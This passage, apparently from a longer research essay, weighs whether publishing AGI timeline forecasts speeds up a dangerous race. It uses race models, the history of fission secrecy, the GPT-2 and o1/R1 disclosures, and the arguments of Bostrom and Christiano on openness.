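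The model covers only how careful the winner is, not when capabilities arrive, so it can't show how much a disclosure would bring that date forward. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) includes speed by having firms divide their resources between getting to AGI first and making it safe. In its model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on danger reverses at a critical market size. Above that size, firms race even though they expect to lose by achieving AGI. Dividing the same total resources among more firms increases both speed and danger, which is another reason to worry about an estimate that brings in new firms.

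### When a small lead decides the race

In Armstrong and his co-authors' model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They model two states, though the same reasoning can apply to companies. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the two scores, each equal to capability minus safety, the first state wins with probability

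exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)).

This is a logistic contest function, where *m* is the decisiveness of the race, or how reliably a small lead in performance leads to victory. At *m* = 0, each team has a 50% chance of winning. A team with a lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time at *m* = 1, 65% at *m* = 6 and 99% at *m* = 50. As *m* approaches infinity, the model becomes the earlier two-team model.

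Revealing capabilities can make rivals more or less careful. If they discover that they are far apart, both can be more careful because cutting corners would not change who wins. If they discover that they are nearly level, they may sacrifice safety for a small advantage. This second effect is strong only in a decisive race, where luck has little influence on who wins. When luck matters a lot, nearly equal rivals gain little from cutting corners, so they choose more safety even though they know the race is close. If each state knows only its own capabilities, weak states still have a reason to gamble because they assume that they are behind.

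Public information is therefore riskier than private information only when decisiveness is high. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, where capabilities range up to 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public information becomes riskier at a decisiveness of *m* = 6. This is not an extreme value, since a lead of 0.5, half of what a developer would give up for complete safety, would then win 95% of the time. Even if a forecaster knows which kind of information is riskier, the difference may be small. With the same numbers, the formulas for a perfectly decisive race give a risk of about 49.5% in both cases.

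In both models, learning about rivals can make the race safer, but learning one's own capability never does. Unless the race is very decisive, this favours estimates that compare developers over estimates that help each developer judge its own prospects.

Nobody has measured *m* for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low in a new field, where nobody knows which ideas will work, and high near the end of a race, when developers know how to turn money into progress. If scaling laws let companies predict what a larger budget will buy, *m* may already be fairly high. If *m* rises over time, the same comparison of two companies could be helpful in an early year and harmful a few years later.

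A forecast can also change developers' beliefs about how decisive the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that people who expect fast, certain progress are likely to think *m* is high, so they warn that unfounded hype could raise the risk. Their example was excitement about large language models when the experts they cited thought human-level AI was decades away. Kokotajlo and Amodei now give much earlier dates, so the example looks weaker than it did in 2023, but the mechanism doesn't depend on it. A forecaster who gives a wide distribution, as Kokotajlo and Ord do, is less likely to convince a developer that the next small lead will decide the race.

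### Losers can cause disasters too

In both models as described so far, only the winner can cause a disaster. But a company that loses the race could still do great damage while testing an unsafe system. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore define overall safety as a weighted average, γ times the winner's safety plus 1 − γ times the loser's. Only the winner's safety matters when γ = 1, and both matter equally when γ = 0.5.

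The more the loser's safety affects the overall risk, the more dangerous the race becomes, whatever the rivals know. A developer's precautions slow it down as much as before but now reduce only part of the risk, so it takes fewer of them. In the case with *e* = 1 and μ = 2, where two ignorant teams ran no risk, giving both teams' safety equal weight halves the safety they choose and raises the risk to 50%. When enmity is below its maximum, weak developers partly offset this effect by becoming more careful, because they gain something from a rival's success and their own carelessness could now spoil it. But fairly strong developers become the riskiest, and they often win.

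Developers with little chance of winning therefore still matter to a forecaster, because a date that leads a weak company to join the race adds danger even if the company never catches up. For the same reason, safety information is more valuable when many developers can use it. In a plain-language summary of their work, Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest sharing safety knowledge with the leader, which would make it easier for the leader to be careful.

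According to the same summary, leading AI laboratories regularly published capabilities results while investing heavily in safety, which the earlier model did not predict. Some uncertainty about the path of development would explain this, but so would many other things, including their employees' preferences. The summary also warns against changing one's mind too much because of any single model, including the one it describes.

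*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives a little evidence about how competitors behave. People in the experiment chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. This fits both models, which generally predict that the weaker side will take more risks. But the case for revealing capabilities depends on rivals becoming more careful as the gap between them widens, and a general tendency for those behind to take risks doesn't show whether that happens. The participants were also playing a game, with no investors or safety team to answer to.

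### Estimates that turn out to be wrong

In both models, whatever the teams learn is true, but a real forecast may be wrong, and the direction of the error matters. If capabilities are public, enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.8, the leader should choose a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20% risk. If a mistaken forecast convinces it that its lead is only 0.2, it lowers its safety level to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%, even though its rival could never have caught up. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the missile race of the 1950s, in which the United States greatly overestimated its rival, as a real example.

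Now suppose the true lead is 0.2 but the leader believes it is 0.8, so it chooses a safety level of 0.8. If the rival knows the truth, it can win by choosing a safety level just below 0.6, which makes the risk of disaster about 40%. If the leader had also known the truth, it would have chosen 0.2 and the risk would have been 80%. The leader's mistake makes it lose the race but also makes a disaster less likely.

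Exaggerating how close a rival is therefore does more harm in these examples than exaggerating how far behind it is. Rumours about secret breakthroughs, like those about OpenAI that Ruthenis examined, usually make a rival seem closer than it is.

### Developers who might slow down

The teams in these models cannot make agreements. Yet at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, both Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei said they would favour slowing down if their competitors did the same. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote the exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why such coordination is hard. Amodei's answer was that an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

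Economists disagree about whether developers face a coordination problem. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race between countries as a prisoner's dilemma, where each country does better by racing whatever the other does, because it cares about its capability relative to its rival's. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. A catastrophe would hit the winner and the loser alike, so it cancels out when a developer compares racing with waiting, and the fear of coming second determines its choice. If this is right, a credible early date for advances in capabilities makes waiting less attractive, and better information about the danger doesn't offset that effect.

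The risk of disaster affects a developer's choice between racing and stopping if stopping would lower that risk. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can race, slow down or pause at any time while safety methods improve at a fixed rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of those methods, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. Their incentives depend on three numbers: the rate α at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, the rate β at which it shrinks with its rival's, and the speed *g* of safety progress as a fraction of the fastest possible speed of development.

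In the simplest version, the risk is a constant λ per unit of time whenever capability is ahead of safety. If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), firms that start level can't sustain a slowdown by responding to each other's current position. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, slowing down is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. In between, either can happen. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1, so at a risk of 0.9 the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. If safety research sped up so that *g* = 0.75, the limits would fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and racing would no longer be an equilibrium at that risk.

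A published estimate could help in the middle range. Each firm might privately believe the danger is high and still race because it expects its rival to. If both have read the same credible warning and know the other has too, each has more reason to expect restraint from the other, which a private warning to one firm would not provide.

But a forecast with a very late safety date could discourage a slowdown. In the same model, firms pause only if safety is not too far behind capabilities. If the gap is too long, they lose too much profit by waiting, and the systems they have already built remain dangerous in the meantime. A firm that would pause for a one-year gap might decide against it if it believed the gap was nine years, the longest that Amodei's dates imply.

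Secrecy also makes a slowdown harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm's internal progress becomes visible only when it releases an AI model. A firm that secretly races during this delay builds a lead before its rival can respond, and if the delay is long enough, the firm will choose to race. Outside evaluators such as METR can shorten the delay by working inside a company and reporting on its progress. Disclosing progress could start a dangerous race in the earlier models, but in this one it can help sustain a slowdown. Armstrong and colleagues noted the same tension in 2013, warning that secrecy can interfere with building trust.

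When trust is low, though, a modest improvement in transparency can be worse than none. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, firms stop for good instead of varying their speed, and each worries that its rival may be irrational and never stop. In one example, each firm sees only about an 8% chance that the other is rational. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, the firms can agree to stop together at once, because waiting for confirmation would take too long. If the news arrives somewhat faster, each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Once the average delay falls below about 0.6, it becomes worthwhile for a firm to stop first.

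Rivals who cannot agree to stop may still be able to bargain. *The IAEA Solution* models a deal in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. When the rewards of being ahead are high, the deal works only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small, but it doesn't require perfect monitoring. An estimate of the gap could help both sides judge whether such a deal is possible.

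### Governments that take a date seriously

An alarming date may also lead governments to act. In Armstrong and his co-authors' race model, if a regulator forced every team to keep its safety level at 0.8 or higher, the risk could not exceed 20%, however much the teams knew about each other. Suppose publishing an estimate moves two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 2 from private to public knowledge, which raises the risk from 33% to 42%. A chance of a little under 40% that the estimate also leads to this rule would cancel the increase.

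Slowing AI development has some political support. Fudenberg and Koh report that after Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk voiced support. More than 1,300 people also signed a letter asking the US government to back international work on the tools for a slowdown. Critics answered that government intervention could mainly protect established companies from competition.

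Governments may also respond by racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials might accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control if the alternative is to fall behind a rival. But *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. It uses a logistic function like that of Emery-Xu and colleagues, in which greater technological uncertainty makes the leader less certain to win. An official who reads a forecast as proof that little technological uncertainty remains would see less reason to hold back.

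A national rule also covers only some of the competitors. Suppose enmity is 1 and a domestic company leads a foreign one by 0.3. Without a rule, the domestic company chooses a safety level of 0.3 and wins with a 70% risk of disaster. If its government requires a level of 0.8, the foreign company can win with a safety level just below 0.5, and the risk falls to about 50%. The rule makes a disaster less likely but lets the foreign company win, which the government considers as bad as a disaster at this level of enmity.

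## Checking what past disclosure and secrecy did

Historical evidence is needed to learn how rivals actually reacted to a disclosure, because game theory can only suggest how they might react. Even with that evidence, it is hard to measure how much the disclosure sped up a capability, because nobody can observe when the capability would have arrived without it.

The effect also depends on whether people publish a method, demonstrate a capability without explaining it, or publish a forecast. Most of the historical evidence concerns methods and demonstrations, so it is only indirect evidence about forecasts.

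### The attempt to keep fission secret

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons can split uranium atoms. If each split, or fission, released enough neutrons to split more atoms, the resulting chain reaction could power a city or a bomb. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933. The historian Spencer Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that Szilard suggested in 1935 that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he was then considering.

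Szilard tried again in New York in January 1939. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would happen and taking precautions.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was also studying fission. In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, he says he proposed that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if fission released neutrons. But he presented the letter as background to a cable he might send, and for weeks no cable came. Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie that week. He said he supposed every nuclear physics laboratory was working on fission, and he didn't mention secrecy.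 In March the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had found the same thing, and after Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, they agreed to delay their own papers. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan. Niels Bohr went along with it, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

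Joliot-Curie refused. He disliked secrecy on principle, and his team doubted that everyone would keep a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. If others published first, the French might lose credit and funding. They had also seen an American news report that wrongly implied the main result was already public. And they thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. Weart notes that they were right about the only bomb anyone had then imagined, which would have needed tons of natural uranium. Their timing estimate made publication look safer than it was, because it left out designs nobody had thought of yet.

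On 22 April the French reported that each fission released between three and four neutrons. In Britain the physicist George Thomson decided to warn his government, and in Germany physicists wrote to the education ministry and the war office. Weart concludes that the French results set off official research programmes in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

This is good evidence that a published result can start rival programmes, but it doesn't show how much sooner they started. German physicists already knew about fission and might have counted the neutrons themselves. But only the Paris and Columbia groups were doing this difficult experiment, so silence from both might have gained some time. The French figure was also too high (the true value is about 2.5), so governments were reacting partly to an error that made the goal look easier. Columbia's estimate of two had made a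 chain reaction look barely possible.

### Withholding the graphite results

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but most of those in neutral America did not. The following spring, Fermi and his colleague Herbert Anderson measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and found that it absorbs very few. A reactor of the kind they planned needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The result suggested that graphite, a form of carbon, could serve as one, and graphite was much easier to get than the main alternative, heavy water. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but George Pegram, a senior colleague, eventually persuaded him to keep it secret.

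In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe tested graphite and concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. Germany relied on heavy water instead and never had enough of it. Weart wrote that if Fermi had published his figure for carbon's neutron absorption, the course of the war might conceivably have changed.

More recent work gives a different explanation of the German decision. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, recalculated both countries' measurements with modern data. Pure carbon has a neutron absorption of 3.2 millibarns. The graphite that completed the first American reactor had 4.1, and the German graphite that Bothe tested had 7.7. Bothe made an error, but his graphite was also much worse than the American graphite, mainly because it contained boron, which strongly absorbs neutrons.

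Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron within months. The German army knew about the boron when it reviewed the project in February 1942, but judged purer carbon practically impossible to produce. Siemens had made its graphite from American petroleum coke before the war, but those imports had stopped in January 1940. The Americans had found an unusually pure coke in Pennsylvania, and their government gave reactor graphite the highest wartime priority. Even so, American graphite had been so close to the limit that Szilard and Fermi seriously considered other moderators.

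If this is right, Fermi's figure would probably have helped Germany less than Weart supposed. Werner Heisenberg had already predicted an absorption of 3 millibarns in 1939. Fermi's 1940 measurement gave the same value, almost certainly by mistake. Publication would have given German physicists a reason to distrust Bothe's result, but they would still have needed purer coke or a way to remove the boron, and nobody invented a suitable method until 1947. An earlier hint might have led them to look for better material in 1940, but Park and colleagues do not examine this possibility. The graphite case is therefore weak evidence that silence stopped a rival. The secrecy may also have hindered the Allies, because British researchers didn't have Fermi's figure and regarded carbon as an unlikely choice.

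A paper by Louis Turner of Princeton is a better example of a secret worth keeping. In May 1940 he proposed that a reactor could turn common uranium into a new element that would undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded him to delay the paper, but a secret is hard to keep when some of the people who hold part of it don't know that it is dangerous. In June two Berkeley physicists published the first step of the same process because they hadn't noticed its connection with fission.

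By then the physicist Gregory Breit was asking journals to send him their fission papers before publication. His committee approved harmless papers and held back the rest, and within a few weeks it controlled American publication on fission without any government involvement. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted in Science for the People, writes that early self-censorship "morphed, surprisingly quickly, into a system of government control".

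### What Soviet physicists inferred from the silence

Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who had made an important discovery about fission in 1940, noticed that foreign physics journals no longer mentioned the subject and correctly inferred that the Americans had made their fission research secret. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge work on uranium, after earlier letters to a lower official had brought no reply. Pais (1990), in *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs*, describes the letter, which *Moscow News* first printed in full in 1988. Bostrom warned of this danger, that an attempt to hide an idea can show an adversary that it is valuable.

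Historians are unsure how much the letter achieved. Soviet intelligence had meanwhile obtained the Maud Report, in which a British committee concluded that an atomic bomb was feasible, and had learned of a German project. According to a review of David Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books, this intelligence made Stalin think seriously about resuming nuclear research, and it is not clear whether the letter alone would have made a difference. Stalin approved a programme in late 1942, but it remained small and slow.

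Published science had even less effect. In February 1941 Maslov, in his *Letter to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, urged military work on atomic energy and cited recent research, most of it published abroad. But the Academy of Sciences had decided a few months earlier that too little was known to justify asking for major funding. After Germany invaded in June 1941, other defence projects took priority.

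The bombing of Hiroshima had a much larger effect. Two weeks later, on 20 August 1945, Stalin set up a special committee and turned the project into a high-priority industrial effort, according to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*. The end of the war also contributed to the change, since it left the Soviet Union with more resources to spare. The first Soviet test followed in August 1949. No one can say how much of that speed came from knowing that a bomb would work, because Soviet scientists also had detailed reports from the spy Klaus Fuchs and the official American account of the project, the Smyth Report.

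Stolen methods could also mislead. Fuchs passed on early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, and Soviet scientists tried in vain until early 1954 to make that design work, as Holloway explains in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996). Robert Oppenheimer told Pais that he hoped Fuchs had revealed everything he knew about it, because that would set the Soviets back several years. But Fuchs's reports also made the Soviet effort more urgent, as did American tests and President Truman's decision to build the weapon.

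Silence can therefore delay a rival or alert one, depending partly on whether anyone can notice that something is missing. Few people outside Princeton could have noticed the absence of Turner's paper, but any physicist with a library could see that papers on fission had stopped appearing in the journals. A forecaster who has never published an estimate can keep quiet without attracting attention. This is harder for a forecaster who updates a public forecast every few months, or who has promised a sequel, as Kokotajlo had before he joined OpenAI.

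### GPT-2 and the step from o1 to R1

AI companies usually disclose a capability after they have built it, so the disclosure can't make that capability first exist any sooner. But it can help other developers get the capability sooner, and the extra competition may speed up later capabilities.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. The company published a paper about the model but released only a small version, because it feared people would use the full model to produce fake news or impersonate others. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

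In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, released a model of the same size. They estimated that reproducing it would cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, and said they had no prior experience with language models. OpenAI also reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. By withholding the full model, OpenAI had kept a comparable one from the public for about six months. The delay gave researchers some time to study misuse and detection, but OpenAI had already demonstrated the capability and described much of the method. OpenAI may also have drawn attention to the model by calling it too risky to release.

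OpenAI kept more of the method secret with o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. When it released a preview on 12 September 2024, it said it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, and that results improved when the model had more time to reason. It did not publish the training method and hid the model's full reasoning from users. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of a reasoning model ten weeks later. On 20 January 2025, just over four months after the o1 preview, it released DeepSeek-R1, which performed about as well as o1 on several mathematics and coding tests.

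The demonstration may have persuaded DeepSeek to put more effort into reasoning models. But DeepSeek was already working in this direction and had published a reinforcement learning method for mathematics in February 2024. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, while DeepSeek said R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. The four months could therefore be due to the demonstration, independent progress, copying, or some mixture of them.

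DeepSeek published both its method and the finished model. Within days, researchers at Berkeley used a similar method to teach a small model a number game for about $30 in computing costs. This was far easier than building R1, but it shows how quickly others can try a published method. R1 matched o1 on tests, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used it for economically valuable work.

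### How far open models trail closed ones

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while companies keep closed models on their own servers. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that since January the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. On its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, the average gap was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a gap of three months and about 7 points.

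The lag is longer on some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities and about 7 months for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Public tests may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares public and private tests and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a measured lag of four months would actually be nearly eight. Interconnects adds that standard tests use simple set-ups instead of the coding tools that developers train their models to use.

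These lags don't measure how much seeing the earlier result sped up the later one. Suppose an open model matches a closed model four months after the closed model's release. Seeing the closed model saved the open model's developers eight months if they would otherwise have needed a year from that release, but it saved them nothing if they would have finished in four months anyway.

The lag is more useful for judging the effect of a company also publishing its method. If competitors would match a released model within four months anyway, publishing the method can save them at most four months on that capability. This limit is rough because it depends on the skill and the test. It also applies only to capabilities a company has already shown to the public, so it doesn't limit the harm from publishing an idea no company has used yet, like the combination of X and Y that worried the MIRI commenter.

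### Whether published forecasts changed anything

The closest historical parallels to AI forecasts are warnings about what physicists might soon be able to build. The German physicists who wrote to their government in 1939 helped start an official programme. That year, Szilard and Albert Einstein also prompted the US government to form a uranium committee, but Weart describes the committee as almost inactive the following spring. These warnings reached officials privately, and their effect depended heavily on who received them.

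Beliefs about a rival's timing mattered more in 1950. American estimates of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb had varied widely, and it tested one much earlier than the United States had expected. Advocates of the hydrogen bomb argued that the Soviets might be ahead on that too. Holloway presents this as the argument that prevailed when Truman decided to go ahead, although a scientific committee under Oppenheimer had opposed the weapon. Such fears can speed up a programme, as the race models predict, but here they followed a real test and not just a forecast.

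The evidence about the effects of recent AI forecasts is thin and mostly anecdotal. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness", a long essay arguing that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. He then founded an investment fund of the same name that managed more than $1.5 billion by August 2025, according to The Wall Street Journal. This suggests some investors took his views seriously. But the fund mainly bought existing shares in listed companies, which doesn't give those companies new money to spend on AI.

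The essay also predicted that the US government would start its own AGI project. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Aschenbrenner may have influenced the commissioners, but they could also have got the idea elsewhere. JD Vance's reference to *AI 2027* doesn't show that the forecast changed his policy either. The Trump administration had already ordered the removal of barriers to AI development in January 2025, more than two months before the forecast came out.

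METR's time horizons have clearly influenced other forecasters, such as Kokotajlo, but any effect on investment is harder to identify. Investors who see METR's chart can also use the models on it and read AI companies' revenue figures, so they might have invested just as much without the chart.

The evidence on public opinion is better. In a 2024 survey experiment with about 2,400 American adults, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some participants that advanced AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave others no forecast. The forecasts made people somewhat more worried about losing jobs to automation, but had little effect on when they expected those losses or on their support for policies such as retraining and a universal basic income. One short text may have less effect than months of news coverage, so the experiment doesn't rule out a larger effect from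 something as widely read as *AI 2027*. Acceleration also depends much more on how a few executives, investors and officials react than on public opinion, and researchers can't easily recruit them for a survey.

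## Weighing acceleration against the value of a public estimate

Nobody has measured how much publishing a forecast shifts the capability date or the safety date. A researcher can still work out how much a given shift would matter and which assumptions could reverse the answer on whether to publish.

### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this calculation are invented. The gap is the capability date minus the safety date, so a positive gap means safety comes first. Suppose a researcher thinks either is equally likely to come first, and represents the gap with a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4 years. There is then about a two-in-three chance that the dates fall within four years of each other.

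If publishing brings the capability date forward by *a* months and the safety date forward by *s* months, the mean moves by *s* − *a* months. The standard deviation is 48 months, so the new chance that safety comes first is

Φ((*s* − *a*) / 48),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point *z* standard deviations above its mean. If the capability comes one month earlier and safety two, the chance is Φ(1/48), or 50.8%. If the capability comes three months earlier and safety one, it is Φ(−2/48), or 48.3%. Publishing adds about 0.8 percentage points in the first case and subtracts about 1.7 in the second.

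Each month of difference between the two effects changes the result by about 0.8 points here. With a standard deviation of two years, the change would be 1.7 points. With the original standard deviation, it would be only 0.1 points if the researcher expected safety to arrive eight years after the capability, because one month rarely changes the order of dates that far apart. A disclosure therefore matters most when the expected dates are close together.

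The table adds two complications, the chance that someone else would publish the same thing and the chance that the estimate is wrong.

| Case | Capability date forward (average) | Safety date forward (average) | Change in the chance that safety comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful estimate | 1 month | 2 months | +0.8 points |
| Harmful estimate | 3 months | 1 month | −1.7 points |
| Helpful, but 75% likely to appear elsewhere at the same time | 0.25 months | 0.5 months | +0.2 points |
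| Harmful, but 75% likely to appear elsewhere at the same time | 0.75 months | 0.25 months | −0.4 points |
| Helpful if right, but 50% likely to be wrong | 1 month | 0.5 months | −0.4 points |

If others would publish the same estimate, the good and the harm of publishing it shrink together, so a harmful estimate stays harmful. If they would publish it a month later and everyone would react in the same way, publishing first can't move either date by more than about a month or change the chance by more than about 0.8 percentage points up or down.

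But others may plan to publish only part of the estimate. Suppose a similar date is about to appear anyway, and the researcher would add a list of unsolved safety problems that brings the safety date forward by two months. The researcher's date would then add no acceleration, and publishing would be worth 1.7 points. Researchers can also use this reasoning as an excuse to publish. If ten of them each publish because they expect one of the others to, the estimate comes out even if all ten would have preferred that no one publish it.

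The last row assumes that investors and rival developers react to the date whether or not it is right, so the capability comes one month earlier. Safety researchers gain two months if the estimate is right and lose one if it is wrong, because they prepare for the wrong year. Publishing then helps only if the estimate has more than a two-thirds chance of being right.

### Bostrom on different kinds of openness

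The values of *a* and *s* depend on what the researcher publishes. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom compares the kinds of openness available to an AI developer. He is concerned with how to make an advanced AI do what its designers intend and how to ensure that whoever controls it uses it for the common good.

He thinks openness about safety techniques is unambiguously good, provided it doesn't reveal too much else. Outsiders may help more with safety than with capabilities, because a developer might believe for a long time that an unsafe model is safe, whereas a model that can't do a task fails visibly. Outsiders may also be more willing to work on safety because everyone shares its benefits.

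Bostrom also generally welcomes openness about a project's goals, plans and governance. If rivals expect to benefit from a developer's success, they have less reason to cut corners, which would count as lower enmity in the race models.

Openness about capabilities and expected progress has mixed effects. It helps governments and the public to plan, and it could bring more money into safety when the danger is greatest. But it might also intensify the race. Governments would also learn when to take over a leading project, which could be good or bad depending on who would otherwise control the AI. Publishing a capability date alone would have the same mixed effects.

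His main worry is openness about science and source code. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them end up close to the front. Suppose it takes six months to build and test a control method after the rest of the system works. A developer with a year's lead can do this and still be first, but one with a month's lead can't. The same problem arises if a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. An inside-view account that names a promising combination of methods is partly openness about science, so publishing it could do harm by making the race closer as well as earlier.

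Bostrom allows an exception for science published long before advanced AI arrives. It would have spread anyway by the time the race became dangerous, so publishing it early would do little harm. This argument was more plausible in 2017 than it is now. If OpenAI meets its target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a method published in October 2026 will have about a year and a half to spread before then.

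He expected a little more openness to have only a modest effect on the speed of AI development, and he gave more weight to how close the race would be and how many outsiders could contribute. This suggests that a researcher who considers only how many months publishing would speed up AI development may miss the larger effects.

### Present people and all future people

Whether acceleration is harmful depends partly on whose lives count. Bostrom points out that almost 1% of the world's population dies each year. If advanced AI could greatly reduce the death rate, people alive today would have a strong interest in getting it sooner. But if all possible future people count equally, getting it a few months sooner makes almost no difference, and the main aim should be to avoid a catastrophe that would prevent those people from living.

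Publishing the harmful estimate in the table brings the capability forward by three months, which could save up to about 0.25% of living people if AI prevented every death. It also makes safety 1.7 percentage points less likely to come first. Let *p* be the chance that everyone dies if the capability arrives before safety. If only living people count, publishing causes more deaths than it prevents when *p* is above roughly one in seven. If future generations count too, publishing is worse than not publishing even at a very small *p*, because we would lose far more lives to extinction than three months of faster progress could save.

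Someone who cares only about present people should therefore still oppose publishing if they think unsafe AI is very dangerous. Faster AI progress also has some value for people who care mainly about the distant future because, as Bostrom notes, a safe superintelligence might prevent other catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics or nuclear war.

### Christiano's case for sharing what models can do

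In 2023 many people who worried about AI takeover thought that measuring AI models' capabilities might be counterproductive, because the results would attract investment. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had helped start the team that became METR, disagreed. The team had just published some of its tests of GPT-4 and Claude without transcripts or details of the agents (programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks). In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), he argued that the team should eventually share much more. He was willing to include small improvements in agent design if testers couldn't easily separate them from the results.

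Christiano gave several reasons. Developers who underestimate a model take too few precautions, for example against theft. Governments respond largely to evidence of dangerous capabilities. Even a cautious company can fail if it wrongly assumes that its model can't tell a test from real use. He thought that realistic improvements in understanding capabilities could cut the risk by tens of percent. This included understanding how capabilities were likely to change, so his argument also covers forecasts, although most of his examples concern existing models.

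He also thought that sharing would cause less acceleration than people feared. Many developers were already scaling up as fast as they could and were running short of chips and trained staff, so exciting a few more people would add little. People who worked with language models already had a good sense of what the models could do, so published tests mainly informed outsiders. He doubted that progress depended much on any single idea. Within two months of GPT-3's release, for example, several people had independently thought of getting a model to reason in steps before it answers.

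Christiano's most unusual claim was that investment now slows later progress. If companies spend billions on larger language models but only millions on agents, they leave easy improvements to agents undiscovered. When they finally invest, they find these improvements quickly and AI suddenly gets better. Investing earlier leaves fewer of them to find later. Christiano guessed that speeding up AI progress by one day through better agents would slow later progress by half a day, and he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days.

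This would change the harmful estimate in the table. If developers gain three months now but lose half of that later, the capability comes 1.5 months earlier, and the chance that safety comes first falls by 0.4 points instead of 1.7. If they lose 90% of the gain, the capability comes about nine days earlier, and the chance that safety comes first rises by 0.6 points.

Christiano also guessed that a day of safety work would be worth at least twice as much once AI systems were very powerful as it is now, because researchers could study the real dangers. At exactly twice the value, the half day gained later would only offset the day lost now. He thought the trade would probably be positive because later time might be worth much more than that, especially for policy.

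Christiano put the benefits of sharing information about capabilities at 5 to 10 times the harm from acceleration, and called this "a wild guess". In the calculation above, one month of acceleration does about 0.8 points of harm, so the benefits would have to be worth about 4 to 8 points, as much as bringing the safety date forward by 5 to 10 months. Better policy and more careful developers could provide some of this benefit without changing either date, but he did not measure it.

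### Objections to Christiano's argument

Christiano knew that some people believed the opposite about investment, that progress now builds momentum and leads to more progress later. A commenter on his post argued similarly that developers who gain more experience with agents now will know how to make better use of the next, more powerful model. Christiano thought both theory and the previous ten years of AI supported his view, but he admitted that he hadn't fully resolved the question.

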